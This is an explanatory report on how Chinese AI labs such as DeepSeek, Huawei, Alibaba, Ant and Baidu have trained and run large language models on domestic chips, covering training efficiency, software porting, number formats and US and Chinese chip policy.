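# Training AI models on Chinese chips: what Chinese labs have achieved and said

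## Why training is harder than running a model on Chinese chips

Chinese developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have long relied on AI chips from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022, US export controls have limited which of those chips they can buy. The Chinese government also wants them to switch to domestic AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, Baidu's Kunlun and Alibaba's T-Head line. Domestic chips can run a finished model tolerably well, but creating a new model on them is much harder, mostly because of how training works.

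### Training and inference

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pre-training, in which the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one. After every batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers then use smaller training runs, called post-training, to shape this base model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference.

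Inference splits easily into independent pieces. An operator loads a copy of the model onto each of several small groups of chips. If a chip fails, the operator sends its group's requests to the other groups, which keep running. Slow chips cost the operator more money because it needs more of them, but a slow chip in one group does not delay the other copies.

Pre-training uses thousands of chips to train a single model. At every step, each chip processes its share of the data or of the model, and then the chips exchange results so that they all continue from the same updated parameters. Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Ultra MoE*, measured 17.2 seconds for one complete pass on about 6,000 Ascend chips. A run repeats such passes for weeks. One slow chip or link keeps all the other chips waiting. A crash stops the whole run, and the engineers have to go back to the last checkpoint, a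 saved copy of the run's state. A faulty software routine can be worse, because the wrong numbers it produces spread into the shared parameters.

All this happens on Nvidia's hardware too. Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, gives an unusually full account of the interruptions. Pre-training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia chips, and the run recovered 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median wait for the first resumed training step was under ten minutes, but the cluster then took most of another hour to return to full speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before reaching full speed. Steps that counted toward the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time.

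An hour-long restart is tolerable when failures come every five hours. If they came every hour, the cluster would hardly ever reach full speed, although the same chips might still work acceptably for inference. Such instability reportedly contributed to the delay of R2, a model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend chips.

### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is the software layer through which programs use Nvidia's chips, and CANN is Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips. Most researchers rarely write code for either directly. They write models in a framework such as PyTorch, using operations like matrix multiplication. For each operation, the framework needs a kernel, a small routine written for the specific chip.

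Moving a model from CUDA to CANN therefore means finding an Ascend kernel for every operation the model uses and writing any that do not exist. Engineers also have to replace the routines that pass data between chips, tune the ported code for speed, and check that it still produces correct results. Training requires porting more code than inference does, so more can go wrong. Inference needs only the forward calculation, from input to output, while training also needs the backward calculation, which works out how to change each parameter, and the code that makes those changes.

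Even moving between two generations of Nvidia chips can cause problems. When Reflection's engineers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, they found a correctness problem in a kernel for attention, the operation that relates a text's tokens to one another. They eventually chose a different size for part of the model, one that more kernels supported.

*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early 2025 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, guessed that a full migration would take a company like DeepSeek several years. It cited the precedent of Google, which needed two to three years to get significant results from moving its own AI work off Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek has the added problem that it wrote some of its fastest code in PTX, a lower-level language than CUDA that works only on Nvidia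 hardware. However, engineers who can write PTX could also improve CANN.

CSIS harshly criticized CANN as it then stood, citing a September 2024 *Financial Times* report in which even Huawei employees found it "difficult and unstable to use". It also relayed a report that DeepSeek had tested Ascend chips and found them unattractive for training, but that the Ascend 910C delivered roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in inference. These accounts are second-hand and nearly two years old, but they are consistent with training being harder than inference on these chips.

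### Measuring a training run

The usual yardstick for a training run is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run turns into useful work:

MFU = useful operations per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

"Useful" covers only the arithmetic the model itself requires. If the software throws away an intermediate result to save memory and recalculates it later, the second calculation does not count.

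By a common rule, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one. Many large models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which divide most of their parameters into blocks called experts and use only a few of the blocks for any one token, so only some of their parameters are active at a time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

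Suppose a lab has 6,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 teraflops (400 trillion operations per second). At an MFU of 30%, each chip does 120 teraflops of useful work, and the run takes about 53 days. At 15%, it takes about 106 days. Neither figure includes time lost to crashes.

### A run that worked: Pangu Ultra MoE

Huawei published its account of Pangu Ultra MoE in May 2025. The model has 718 billion parameters, of which 39 billion are active for each token, and the Pangu Team trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips at an MFU of 30.0%. An earlier set-up on about 4,000 chips had reached 18.9%.

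The team began by fitting the model to the chip. Testing many designs at full scale would have cost too much, so the engineers built a simulator of the Ascend 910B and compared about 10,000 configurations in it. The simulator predicted 15.5 seconds per pass for the real run, and the measured time was 17.2. The chosen design had 61 layers and trained nearly 15% faster in simulation than an otherwise identical one with 66. It was also relatively wide, which suits the Ascend because the chip has a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of its memory and links, and wide layers give it more to calculate for each number it fetches. The team also recommends making matrix dimensions multiples of 256, because the chip's core unit multiplies 16-by-16 blocks.

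The next problem was communication between chips. An MoE model's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent to the chips that hold the right experts, and links between machines are much slower than links inside one. The engineers had the machines first exchange tokens in bulk, then distribute them internally over the faster links. They also rearranged the schedule so that 95% of the communication took place while the chips were computing.

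To save memory, the software recalculated some intermediate results when it needed them again and temporarily moved others to the host computer. Because the slowest chip limits the speed of training, the software also predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips to even out the load.

The largest single gain in MFU over the baseline came from changes on the host side, where ordinary processors had been too slow in handing work to the Ascend chips. This suggests that a good part of Ascend's shortfall came from the system around the chip and could be reduced through better engineering.

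All of this comes from Huawei, which makes the chip and had an obvious interest in a good result. In Huawei's comparison, the model roughly matched DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scoring a little higher on some tests and a little lower on others. The run is good evidence that Ascend chips can train a very large model, but much weaker evidence that another company could do the same, since the Pangu Team could write missing kernels with the chip's designers, who were in the same firm.

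### Why MFU alone misleads

Reflection reports an MFU of 21% for its pre-training in steady operation, well below Huawei's 30%. But it calculates this against the 2,250-teraflop peak of Nvidia's B300, so each chip did about 470 teraflops of useful work, more than a 400-teraflop chip could do even at 100% MFU.

Huawei's throughput figure allows a rougher comparison. Its cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 57 useful teraflops per chip by the six-operations rule. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 to train V3, or about 330 useful teraflops per chip. The last column below applies each rate to a run of V3's size on 6,000 chips.

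| Run | Chip | MFU | Useful teraflops per chip | Days for a V3-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Nvidia B300 | 21% | 470 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | – | 330 | 19 |
| Worked example | 400-teraflop chip | 30% | 120 | 53 |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei Ascend | 30% | 57 | 111 |

The figure of 57 useful teraflops in the Ascend row is probably too low. At an MFU of 30%, it would imply a peak of only 190 teraflops, and Huawei may well have counted work that the simple rule omits, such as the core of the attention calculation. Even if the rule misses half of the useful work, the B300 would still be about four times as fast.

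The percentage can also depend on which peak speed is used. Chips calculate faster in FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits, than in the usual 16-bit formats. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) divides by the B300's 16-bit peak even for 8-bit runs, and warns that the result does not measure utilization of the FP8 peak.

MFU also leaves out most of the time lost to crashes. By the same rule, training Beam required almost exactly as much arithmetic as training DeepSeek-V3, and at Beam's steady speed it would have taken about 13 days. It took 21.9 days, partly because Reflection also lent the cluster to other work for 1.7 days.

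### Pressure from Washington and Beijing

The first broad US controls on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, limited processing power and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and complied with the rules until the US tightened them in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a weakened model. In January 2025 the US government also tried to restrict the supply of China's domestic chips, with a rule meant to keep Chinese designers from having advanced chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

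In December 2025 President Trump made a larger concession, saying that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. A January 2026 rule then allowed case-by-case licences, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle to using foreign chips. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that it had told new data center projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly received its own order. In June 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centers running on 80% Chinese technology.

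Beijing has not shut Nvidia out completely. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under individual import licences, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed to investors on November 17 that the company had stopped these shipments, but did not give a reason.

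The other way for Chinese labs to use the best Nvidia chips was to rent them in foreign data centers. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* (2026) reports that a US rule announced that same month requires licenses for chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and makes it harder for data centers anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access. By December 2, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic alternatives, according to four unnamed people in ChinaTechNews.com's *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The AI startup Moonshot warned that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

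## DeepSeek: the R2 delay, the V3.1 number format, and V4

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, became known worldwide in January 2025 when it released its reasoning model R1. The most widely reported failure to train a model on Chinese chips involved R1's planned successor, R2.

### The failed R2 run

The *Financial Times* broke the story on August 14, 2025, in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips*. Olcott and Wu (2025) reported that Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after R1's release. They wrote that DeepSeek then ran into persistent technical problems while training R2 on Ascend, and went back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. Their sources, three unnamed people, said these problems were the main reason for R2's delay.

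The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports, citing the same article, that Huawei sent engineers to help on site, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run, and R2 missed its planned May launch. Industry sources told the newspaper that Chinese chips were behind Nvidia's in stability, links between chips and software. These weaknesses matter far less for inference than for training.

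Accounts differ on when DeepSeek came under pressure to use Huawei's chips. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025) places it after the US ban on H20 sales in April. The *Financial Times* account fits a May launch better, since a request in mid-April would have left DeepSeek only a few weeks to try the new chips.

Ascend was probably not the only cause of the delay. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) also mentions data labelling that took longer than planned. SiliconANGLE relays a report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was disappointed with R2's progress and wanted more time to improve it. TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's R2 model delayed as Beijing pressures the lab to ditch Nvidia* (2025) cites a commentator who doubted the chip story altogether and thought it relied on half-baked rumours and patronage politics.

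Neither The Decoder nor SiliconANGLE reports a reply from DeepSeek, the number of chips, or the stage at which training failed. The stage matters because DeepSeek had made R1 by post-training an existing base model, V3. If it planned R2 the same way, the failed run may have been much smaller than a full pre-training run.

DeepSeek never released a model called R2. A week after the *Financial Times* article, it released V3.1, an update of V3 that can answer directly or reason step by step first. V3.2 followed later in 2025 and V4 in April 2026.

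### V3.1 and the UE8M0 format

On August 21, 2025, DeepSeek said in a one-line comment on the Chinese platform WeChat that V3.1's number format, UE8M0 FP8, was for "next-generation domestic chips" that would come out soon.

UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factors used with E4M3, the FP8 format that holds the model's values. An E4M3 number has one bit for the sign, four for the exponent and three for the digits, with a maximum value of 448. Many values in a model fall outside the range that E4M3 handles well, so the software groups the values into blocks and divides each block by a shared scale before storing it. To recover a value, the chip multiplies the stored number by that scale. UE8M0 uses all eight of its bits for the exponent, so the scale can only be a power of two, such as ½, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

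Suppose the largest value in a block is 3,000:

1. 3,000 ÷ 448 is about 6.7, the smallest scale that would make the value fit.
2. UE8M0 cannot hold 6.7, so the software rounds it up to 8. Rounding down to 4 would give 750, which is too large for E4M3.
3. 3,000 ÷ 8 is 375. In this range E4M3 can hold only multiples of 32, so the software stores the nearest one, 384.
4. The chip later reads the value back as 384 × 8 = 3,072, an error of 2.4%.

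A more precise scale would have returned this particular value exactly, although E4M3 would still have rounded most others in the block.

The coarser scale allows simpler hardware. Multiplying a binary number by a power of two changes only its exponent, so the chip can apply the scale with a small addition and does not need a full multiplier. The scale also takes 8 bits, compared with 32 for an ordinary scaling factor. Spread over a block of 32 values, that is a quarter of a bit per value instead of one bit.

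UE8M0 has no sign bit, so it cannot replace E4M3 for the values themselves, although The Decoder described V3.1 as moving from E4M3 to UE8M0. The format is not specific to Chinese chips, since Nvidia's Blackwell generation also supports UE8M0 scales in hardware.

DeepSeek's comment was about future chips and does not show that it trained V3.1 on Chinese ones. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had no native support for FP8. DeepSeek could have produced power-of-two scales on its Nvidia chips, because software can round a scale to a power of two on any hardware. It also had a good reason to use them if it wanted Chinese chips only for inference, since a model trained with these scales could move to those chips without being converted and losing more precision.

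### Which chips trained V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, in two versions, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the smaller V4-Flash. Gordon (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend processors to train the model, but other evidence from DeepSeek and Huawei supports a weaker claim.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), mentions Ascend when describing a way to speed up communication between chips. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the chips must constantly send tokens to one another. The engineers divided the experts into small groups, which they call waves, so that the chips can calculate with one wave while tokens for the next are still arriving. They tested this on Nvidia and Ascend chips. It made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and some time-critical work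 up to 1.96 times as fast. None of these figures is for pre-training, though the time-critical work includes generating answers for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model learns from rewards.

The method could help with the slow links that *Financial Times* sources complained about. For V4-Pro, the engineers calculate that a chip can do all of this communication while it computes, without adding delay, if it performs no more than 6,144 operations for each byte its links can carry. A 400-teraflop chip would need links of only about 65 gigabytes per second.

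Other details in the report point to Nvidia. The engineers published their fused communication code only for CUDA. They checked new kernels against hand-written CUDA versions, and they discuss one attention kernel in terms of streaming multiprocessors, the units that make up an Nvidia chip. They wanted their kernels to give identical results in pre-training, post-training and inference, which suggests, but does not prove, that they also trained mainly on Nvidia chips.

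Huawei went further, saying within hours of the release that its chips had been used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report cited in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. "Part" could mean anything from a stage of pre-training to a short post-training run. In a livestream the same day, Huawei's engineers described adapting V4 to Ascend as inference work. Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, which covered the livestream, added that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced US chips for training.

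There were also reports that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US had not cleared for sale to China. According to Emirates 24/7's *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not said whether export bans covered them.

DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Nvidia hardware and used Ascend chips for a limited part of V4-Flash's training. In June 2026 the *South China Morning Post* called the post-training of V4-Pro on Ascend a major step forward, which would have been odd if DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model on Ascend.

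### Scarce chips and V4's price

DeepSeek was more open about the chips it needed to run V4. When it released the model, it said a shortage of computing power would limit how much work the V4-Pro service could handle until Huawei's Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped at scale in the second half of 2026. It expected to lower V4-Pro's price then. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, far less than the $30 and $25 OpenAI and Anthropic charged, but about twelve times the $0.28 DeepSeek charged for V4-Flash.

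In September DeepSeek released a model that needs less hardware per request. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active while it reads input and 16 billion while it writes. In DeepSeek's tests, its base model performed about as well as V4-Pro's while using a quarter of the active parameters. DeepSeek also shrank the cache that stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The part that must stay in the chips' fast memory takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what V4-Flash needed, so a million-token text needs less than one gigabyte of it.

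By December, Ascend 950 machines were handling a substantial share of the traffic for this model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from two hours of operation. The average request had about 98,000 input tokens, the median wait for the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at roughly 138 tokens per second. The wait was short because most of the input was already cached. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, but they come from a live service and are good evidence that Ascend works for inference at commercial scale.

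### Post-training V4 on Ascend: SLAI T-Rex

The clearest public evidence of training V4 on Ascend comes from a group outside DeepSeek. In June 2026 a team that included Huawei and several Shenzhen research institutes announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The cluster had at least 1,000 of them, according to a Shenzhen government post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The training was "full-parameter", meaning it could adjust all 1.6 trillion parameters.

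In July, Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) published *SLAI T-Rex*, a technical paper on making V4 better at operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and deliveries. They trained DeepSeek's finished models further, first on documents about the subject and then on about 10,000 worked examples. They developed the method on V4-Flash and then applied it to V4-Pro, whose average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%.

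The open-source recipe that the team started from trained V4-Pro at an MFU (share of peak arithmetic speed) of only 11.67%. The team raised this to 34.22%, a little above Huawei's 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE.

Before these changes, communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels. Tokens travelling between experts accounted for only about a seventh of this, because the team used Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a supernode that joins 384 chips with fast links. Most of the rest came from spreading the model's layers over many chips, which was necessary because each had only 64 gigabytes of memory. During training, the software keeps three extra numbers for every parameter. At four bytes each, these come to 19.2 terabytes for V4-Pro, enough to fill the memory of 300 chips. The team moved these numbers to the host computers and fetched them back in pieces, so that most transfers happened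 while the chips were calculating. It also split the attention layers over two chips instead of four, which reduced communication.

Slow kernels were the other large problem. V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only a selection of the earlier ones. Its backward calculation took 17% of all computing time. Most of that went to moving data, and the chip's arithmetic units were busy less than 10% of the time. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, over half of which finished within 20 microseconds. The team built an AI agent to rewrite slow kernels and merged many of the small ones. The backward attention kernel became about 1.2 times as fast, and one normalization kernel became almost 12 times as fast.

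These results show that a well-supported team can get V4 to train efficiently on Ascend, but not that it could pre-train such a model from scratch. The paper's stability test trained V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps without a skipped step or an invalid number. The run covered at most 840 million tokens, while DeepSeek pre-trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, more than 50,000 times as many. Such a short run shows little about how often a cluster of thousands of chips would crash over several weeks. The team also left reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek relies on for its reasoning models, to future work.

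### Ascend code and the plan for V5

DeepSeek has since made it easier for others to use Ascend. On September 30, 2026, it released Ascend support for six of the software tools behind its models, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The tools include DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, DeepEP for communication between experts, FlashMLA for attention, and TileLang, a language for writing kernels. TileLang is particularly relevant to training because DeepSeek wrote most of V4's specialized kernels in it and used them for large-scale training as well as inference.

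Shan and Patel think each company in the partnership supplies what the other lacks. Huawei has no frontier lab, apart from its own Pangu team, that can prove the worth of its chips, and DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, possibly 2027. They also call Huawei's ecosystem mature, a much more favorable assessment than CSIS gave CANN, Huawei's software layer, in early 2025.

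Their study of the Ascend 950PR also identified a possible difficulty for training. Only a fraction of the chips and memory stacks meet the target specification, so Huawei sorts them into several variants with different amounts of computing power and memory. If a training cluster mixed these variants, the slower chips would slow down the faster ones.

DeepInfer, the inference code that DeepSeek released on December 1, supports both Nvidia's Blackwell and Ascend. DeepSeek said its own operations had proved that next-generation Chinese hardware can run inference at the highest standard, according to the state-run *Global Times* (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

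On November 3, the Chinese newspaper *STAR Market Daily* reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the newspaper cited several unnamed industry sources and said DeepSeek had until then used Ascend mainly for inference. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) names the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware. Liang also discussed Huawei's systems in remarks to investors that leaked in July.

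Pre-training V4.1-Flash took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operations rule, which gives some idea of the computing power required. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, 6,000 Nvidia H800s could do this in about 25 days. At the rate implied by Huawei's figures for Pangu Ultra MoE, 6,000 of the older Ascend chips would need almost five months, or about ten weeks if the true rate is double that. V5 may well be larger. If so, DeepSeek would need much faster chips, a much larger cluster, or both.

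## Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance: own chips and bought chips

DeepSeek depends on Huawei and Nvidia for its chips, whereas China's largest internet companies can afford to design their own. Alibaba and Baidu have done so for years and ByteDance is working on it, but all three still use chips designed by other companies.

### Alibaba

Alibaba set up its chip unit, T-Head, in 2018. T-Head's AI accelerator, the PPU, which it later sold as Zhenwu, came close to Nvidia's H20 on paper. According to specifications that Chinese state television showed in September 2025, the PPU had 96 gigabytes of memory, the same as the H20, and links of 700 gigabytes per second, against the H20's 900. But coming close to the H20 is a modest achievement, because Nvidia had cut that chip's arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of the H100's.

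The same month, The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that Alibaba had been training smaller models on its own chips since early 2025 but still used Nvidia chips for its most advanced models.

According to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of Alibaba's earnings call on November 19, 2026, chief executive Eddie Wu told investors that the company was already training the next generation of Qwen, its family of language models, on T-Head chips. He also said that Model Studio, the service through which customers use Alibaba's models, was running inference on domestic chips.

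A chief executive's statement to investors is better evidence than an anonymous report, but Wu's prepared remarks did not include the number of chips, the size of the new model or the stage of training. They also did not cover which chips had trained Qwen4 Max, the company's new 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* reports that Wu also said the vast majority of future models from Alibaba and its partners should go through the whole training process on Chinese chips, which implies that most do not yet.

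Qwen is presumably now being trained on the current generation of chips, the Zhenwu M890, or older ones. T-Head plans to start mass production of the next generation, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027 and to offer V900 supernodes at scale in the second quarter. Wu said the V900 has three times the computing performance of the M890. Alibaba Cloud says a single V900 cluster can grow to 500,000 chips, according to 凤凰网's *阿里吴泳铭：千问已在自研芯片上训练下一代模型* (2026). That is a design limit; for comparison, Huawei's Pangu run used about 6,000 chips. A third generation, the J900, should follow in 2028, although Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that it will enter mass production in 2027.

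T-Head also sells to other companies. It had delivered more than 470,000 chips by March 2026, and its annual revenue was running at over 10 billion yuan, according to Wu's figures in *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026). By June the Zhenwu line had more than 650 business customers, and outside customers accounted for over 60%, though it is unclear whether that is a share of customers or of chips. If it is chips, and the share was similar in March, Alibaba's own businesses received fewer than 190,000 of those 470,000.

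To win more outside users, T-Head open-sourced the Zhenwu software stack in July and began renting out supernodes through Alibaba's public cloud (Wang, 2026, *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service*). Access to the code makes it easier for customers moving a model from Nvidia's chips to write missing kernels themselves.

Alibaba tripled the capital of its chip unit, T-Head, in June, the first injection in over three years, according to Cao (2026) in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet*. T-Head then applied confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. It applied on September 11 and will remain a subsidiary, according to an exchange filing cited in Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong*. Only a Reuters report gives the size of the offering, $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027.

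Alibaba still planned large purchases from Nvidia for 2027. According to The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026), it had a bigger budget for Nvidia computing abroad than Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips. After the new US rule on foreign data centers, Alibaba began moving part of its Nvidia budget to T-Head, but by early December it had not decided how much.

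The switch also slows Alibaba down. In September it was aiming for 20 gigawatts of cloud data centers by 2032, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026). Two months later Wu warned that it might lower that target. Growth in its AI cloud business, 53% in the latest quarter, may slow to between 30% and 45% until more of its own chips arrive, according to *Alibaba Cloud* by the newsletter writer Sean (2026). Wu sounded more optimistic about the chips themselves, saying that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*.

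### Ant's Ling models

The best public figures on how much money cheaper chips save come from Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay. *Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how Ant trained two mixture-of-experts models, Ling-Lite and Ling-Plus. Ling-Plus has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant pre-trained it on 9 trillion tokens, which took a little under half as much computation as pre-training DeepSeek-V3.

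Ant used five types of chip and published their specifications but not their names. The last two columns below are not Ant's. One divides the hourly cost by the peak speed, and the other gives the chip that best fits the specifications.

| Device | Peak teraflops | Memory (GB) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour per 100 teraflops | Likely chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 1.9 | Huawei Ascend 910B |
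| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 3.8 | T-Head PPU |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 3.2 | Nvidia A100 or A800 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 2.8 | Nvidia H100 or H800 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 3.8 | Nvidia H20 |

The three Nvidia matches are close to certain. The two Chinese matches are less certain, but they fit a March 2025 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Ant had used chips from Alibaba and Huawei. Ant ordered the list by availability, so the two apparently Chinese chips were the easiest to get and the H20 was the hardest.

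Training on a trillion tokens cost an estimated 6.35 million yuan on Device D and 5.08 million on lower-specification hardware, a saving of 20%. If the cheaper hardware was Device A, the hourly prices show where the saving came from:

1. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan buys about 231,000 hours on Device D. At 7 yuan an hour, 5.08 million buys about 726,000 hours on Device A.
2. By the six-operations rule, a trillion tokens take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. That works out at 208 useful teraflops per chip on D, an MFU of 21%, and 66 on A, an MFU of 18%.
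3. Device A was therefore about 3.1 times as slow, but 3.9 times as cheap.

The saving depends heavily on the assumed price. At 8.75 yuan an hour instead of 7, Device A would have cost as much as Device D. The estimate also covers only computing time, not the engineers' work of moving training between types of chip.

The engineers first checked that basic operations and communication routines gave matching results on the different platforms. When they moved the full training job, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, still differed between platforms. They had to compare whole components, including the attention layers and the router that assigns tokens to experts, and fixed differences in how the frameworks split work between chips. Once the forward calculation matched, they found further errors in the backward calculation, mostly in the router. Each error was small enough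 to look harmless in an isolated test, but together, over many steps, they changed the outcome of training.

Zeng and colleagues also describe sudden spikes in the loss. Most came from an unlucky combination of data and the state of the training software, but faulty or slow chips could also cause them. A wide spike could unbalance the work between experts, and the imbalance tended to grow. The engineers made the software skip the affected update, save the data and retry the step. If the spike came back, the software took a smaller learning step. Zeng and colleagues report that, with these and other measures, the large model trained without any wide spikes or divergence.

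Ant had groups of chips train separately for a while before combining their results, so that slow chips wouldn't hold up fast ones. The groups can combine results after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so a faster group completes more steps. In Ant's tests, this sped up training by as much as 66%.

The Device A and Device D versions of Ling-Plus scored 82.3% and 82.5% on the general knowledge test MMLU, and most of their other scores were about as close. This makes Ling one of the strongest cases of pre-training on what were probably Chinese chips. Unlike Huawei with Pangu, Ant had no chip of its own to promote, though its affiliate Alibaba did. But Ant spread pre-training over all five device types, so the two versions may share part of their training.

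### Baidu

Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, makes the Kunlun line. In April 2025 Baidu announced a cluster of 30,000 of its P800 chips, five times as many chips as Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra MoE. However, Baidu may never use all of them to train a single model.

The best-documented training on Kunlun is smaller. *Qianfan-VL* (Baidu's Qianfan Team, 2025) describes three models that handle images as well as text, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained all three entirely on P800 chips and used more than 5,000 for a single job.

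It did not start from nothing, however. The two larger models began with the finished parameters of Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, and the smallest with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The part that processes images also came from an existing model. Baidu then trained in four stages:

1. On 100 billion tokens, it adjusted only the adapter that connects the image part to the language model. Without this stage, the next one was unstable at first.
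2. On 2.66 trillion tokens, it adjusted the whole model, mostly on reading text in images and on describing them.
3. On 320 billion tokens, it concentrated on business uses such as documents, charts and mathematics.
4. On 1 billion tokens, it taught the model to follow instructions.

By the six-operations rule, the second and third stages took about 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations for the largest model, which is over a third of what DeepSeek-V3 needed and much more than a light adaptation would take. But Meta had already trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia chips with about 15 trillion tokens, five times as many as Baidu added. Qianfan-VL is good evidence that a large Kunlun cluster can sustain long training runs. It is weaker evidence about pre-training from scratch, because training can be unstable early in a run and a finished model is already past that stage.

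The team reports a "scaling efficiency" of over 90%, which is easy to confuse with MFU. Scaling efficiency is the speed per chip in a large cluster divided by the speed per chip in a small one. If a chip achieves 50 useful teraflops in a small group and 45 in a group of 5,000, the efficiency is 90%, whatever the chip's peak. A high figure means that the links and the schedule still work well in the larger cluster, but it doesn't mean that each chip is fast.

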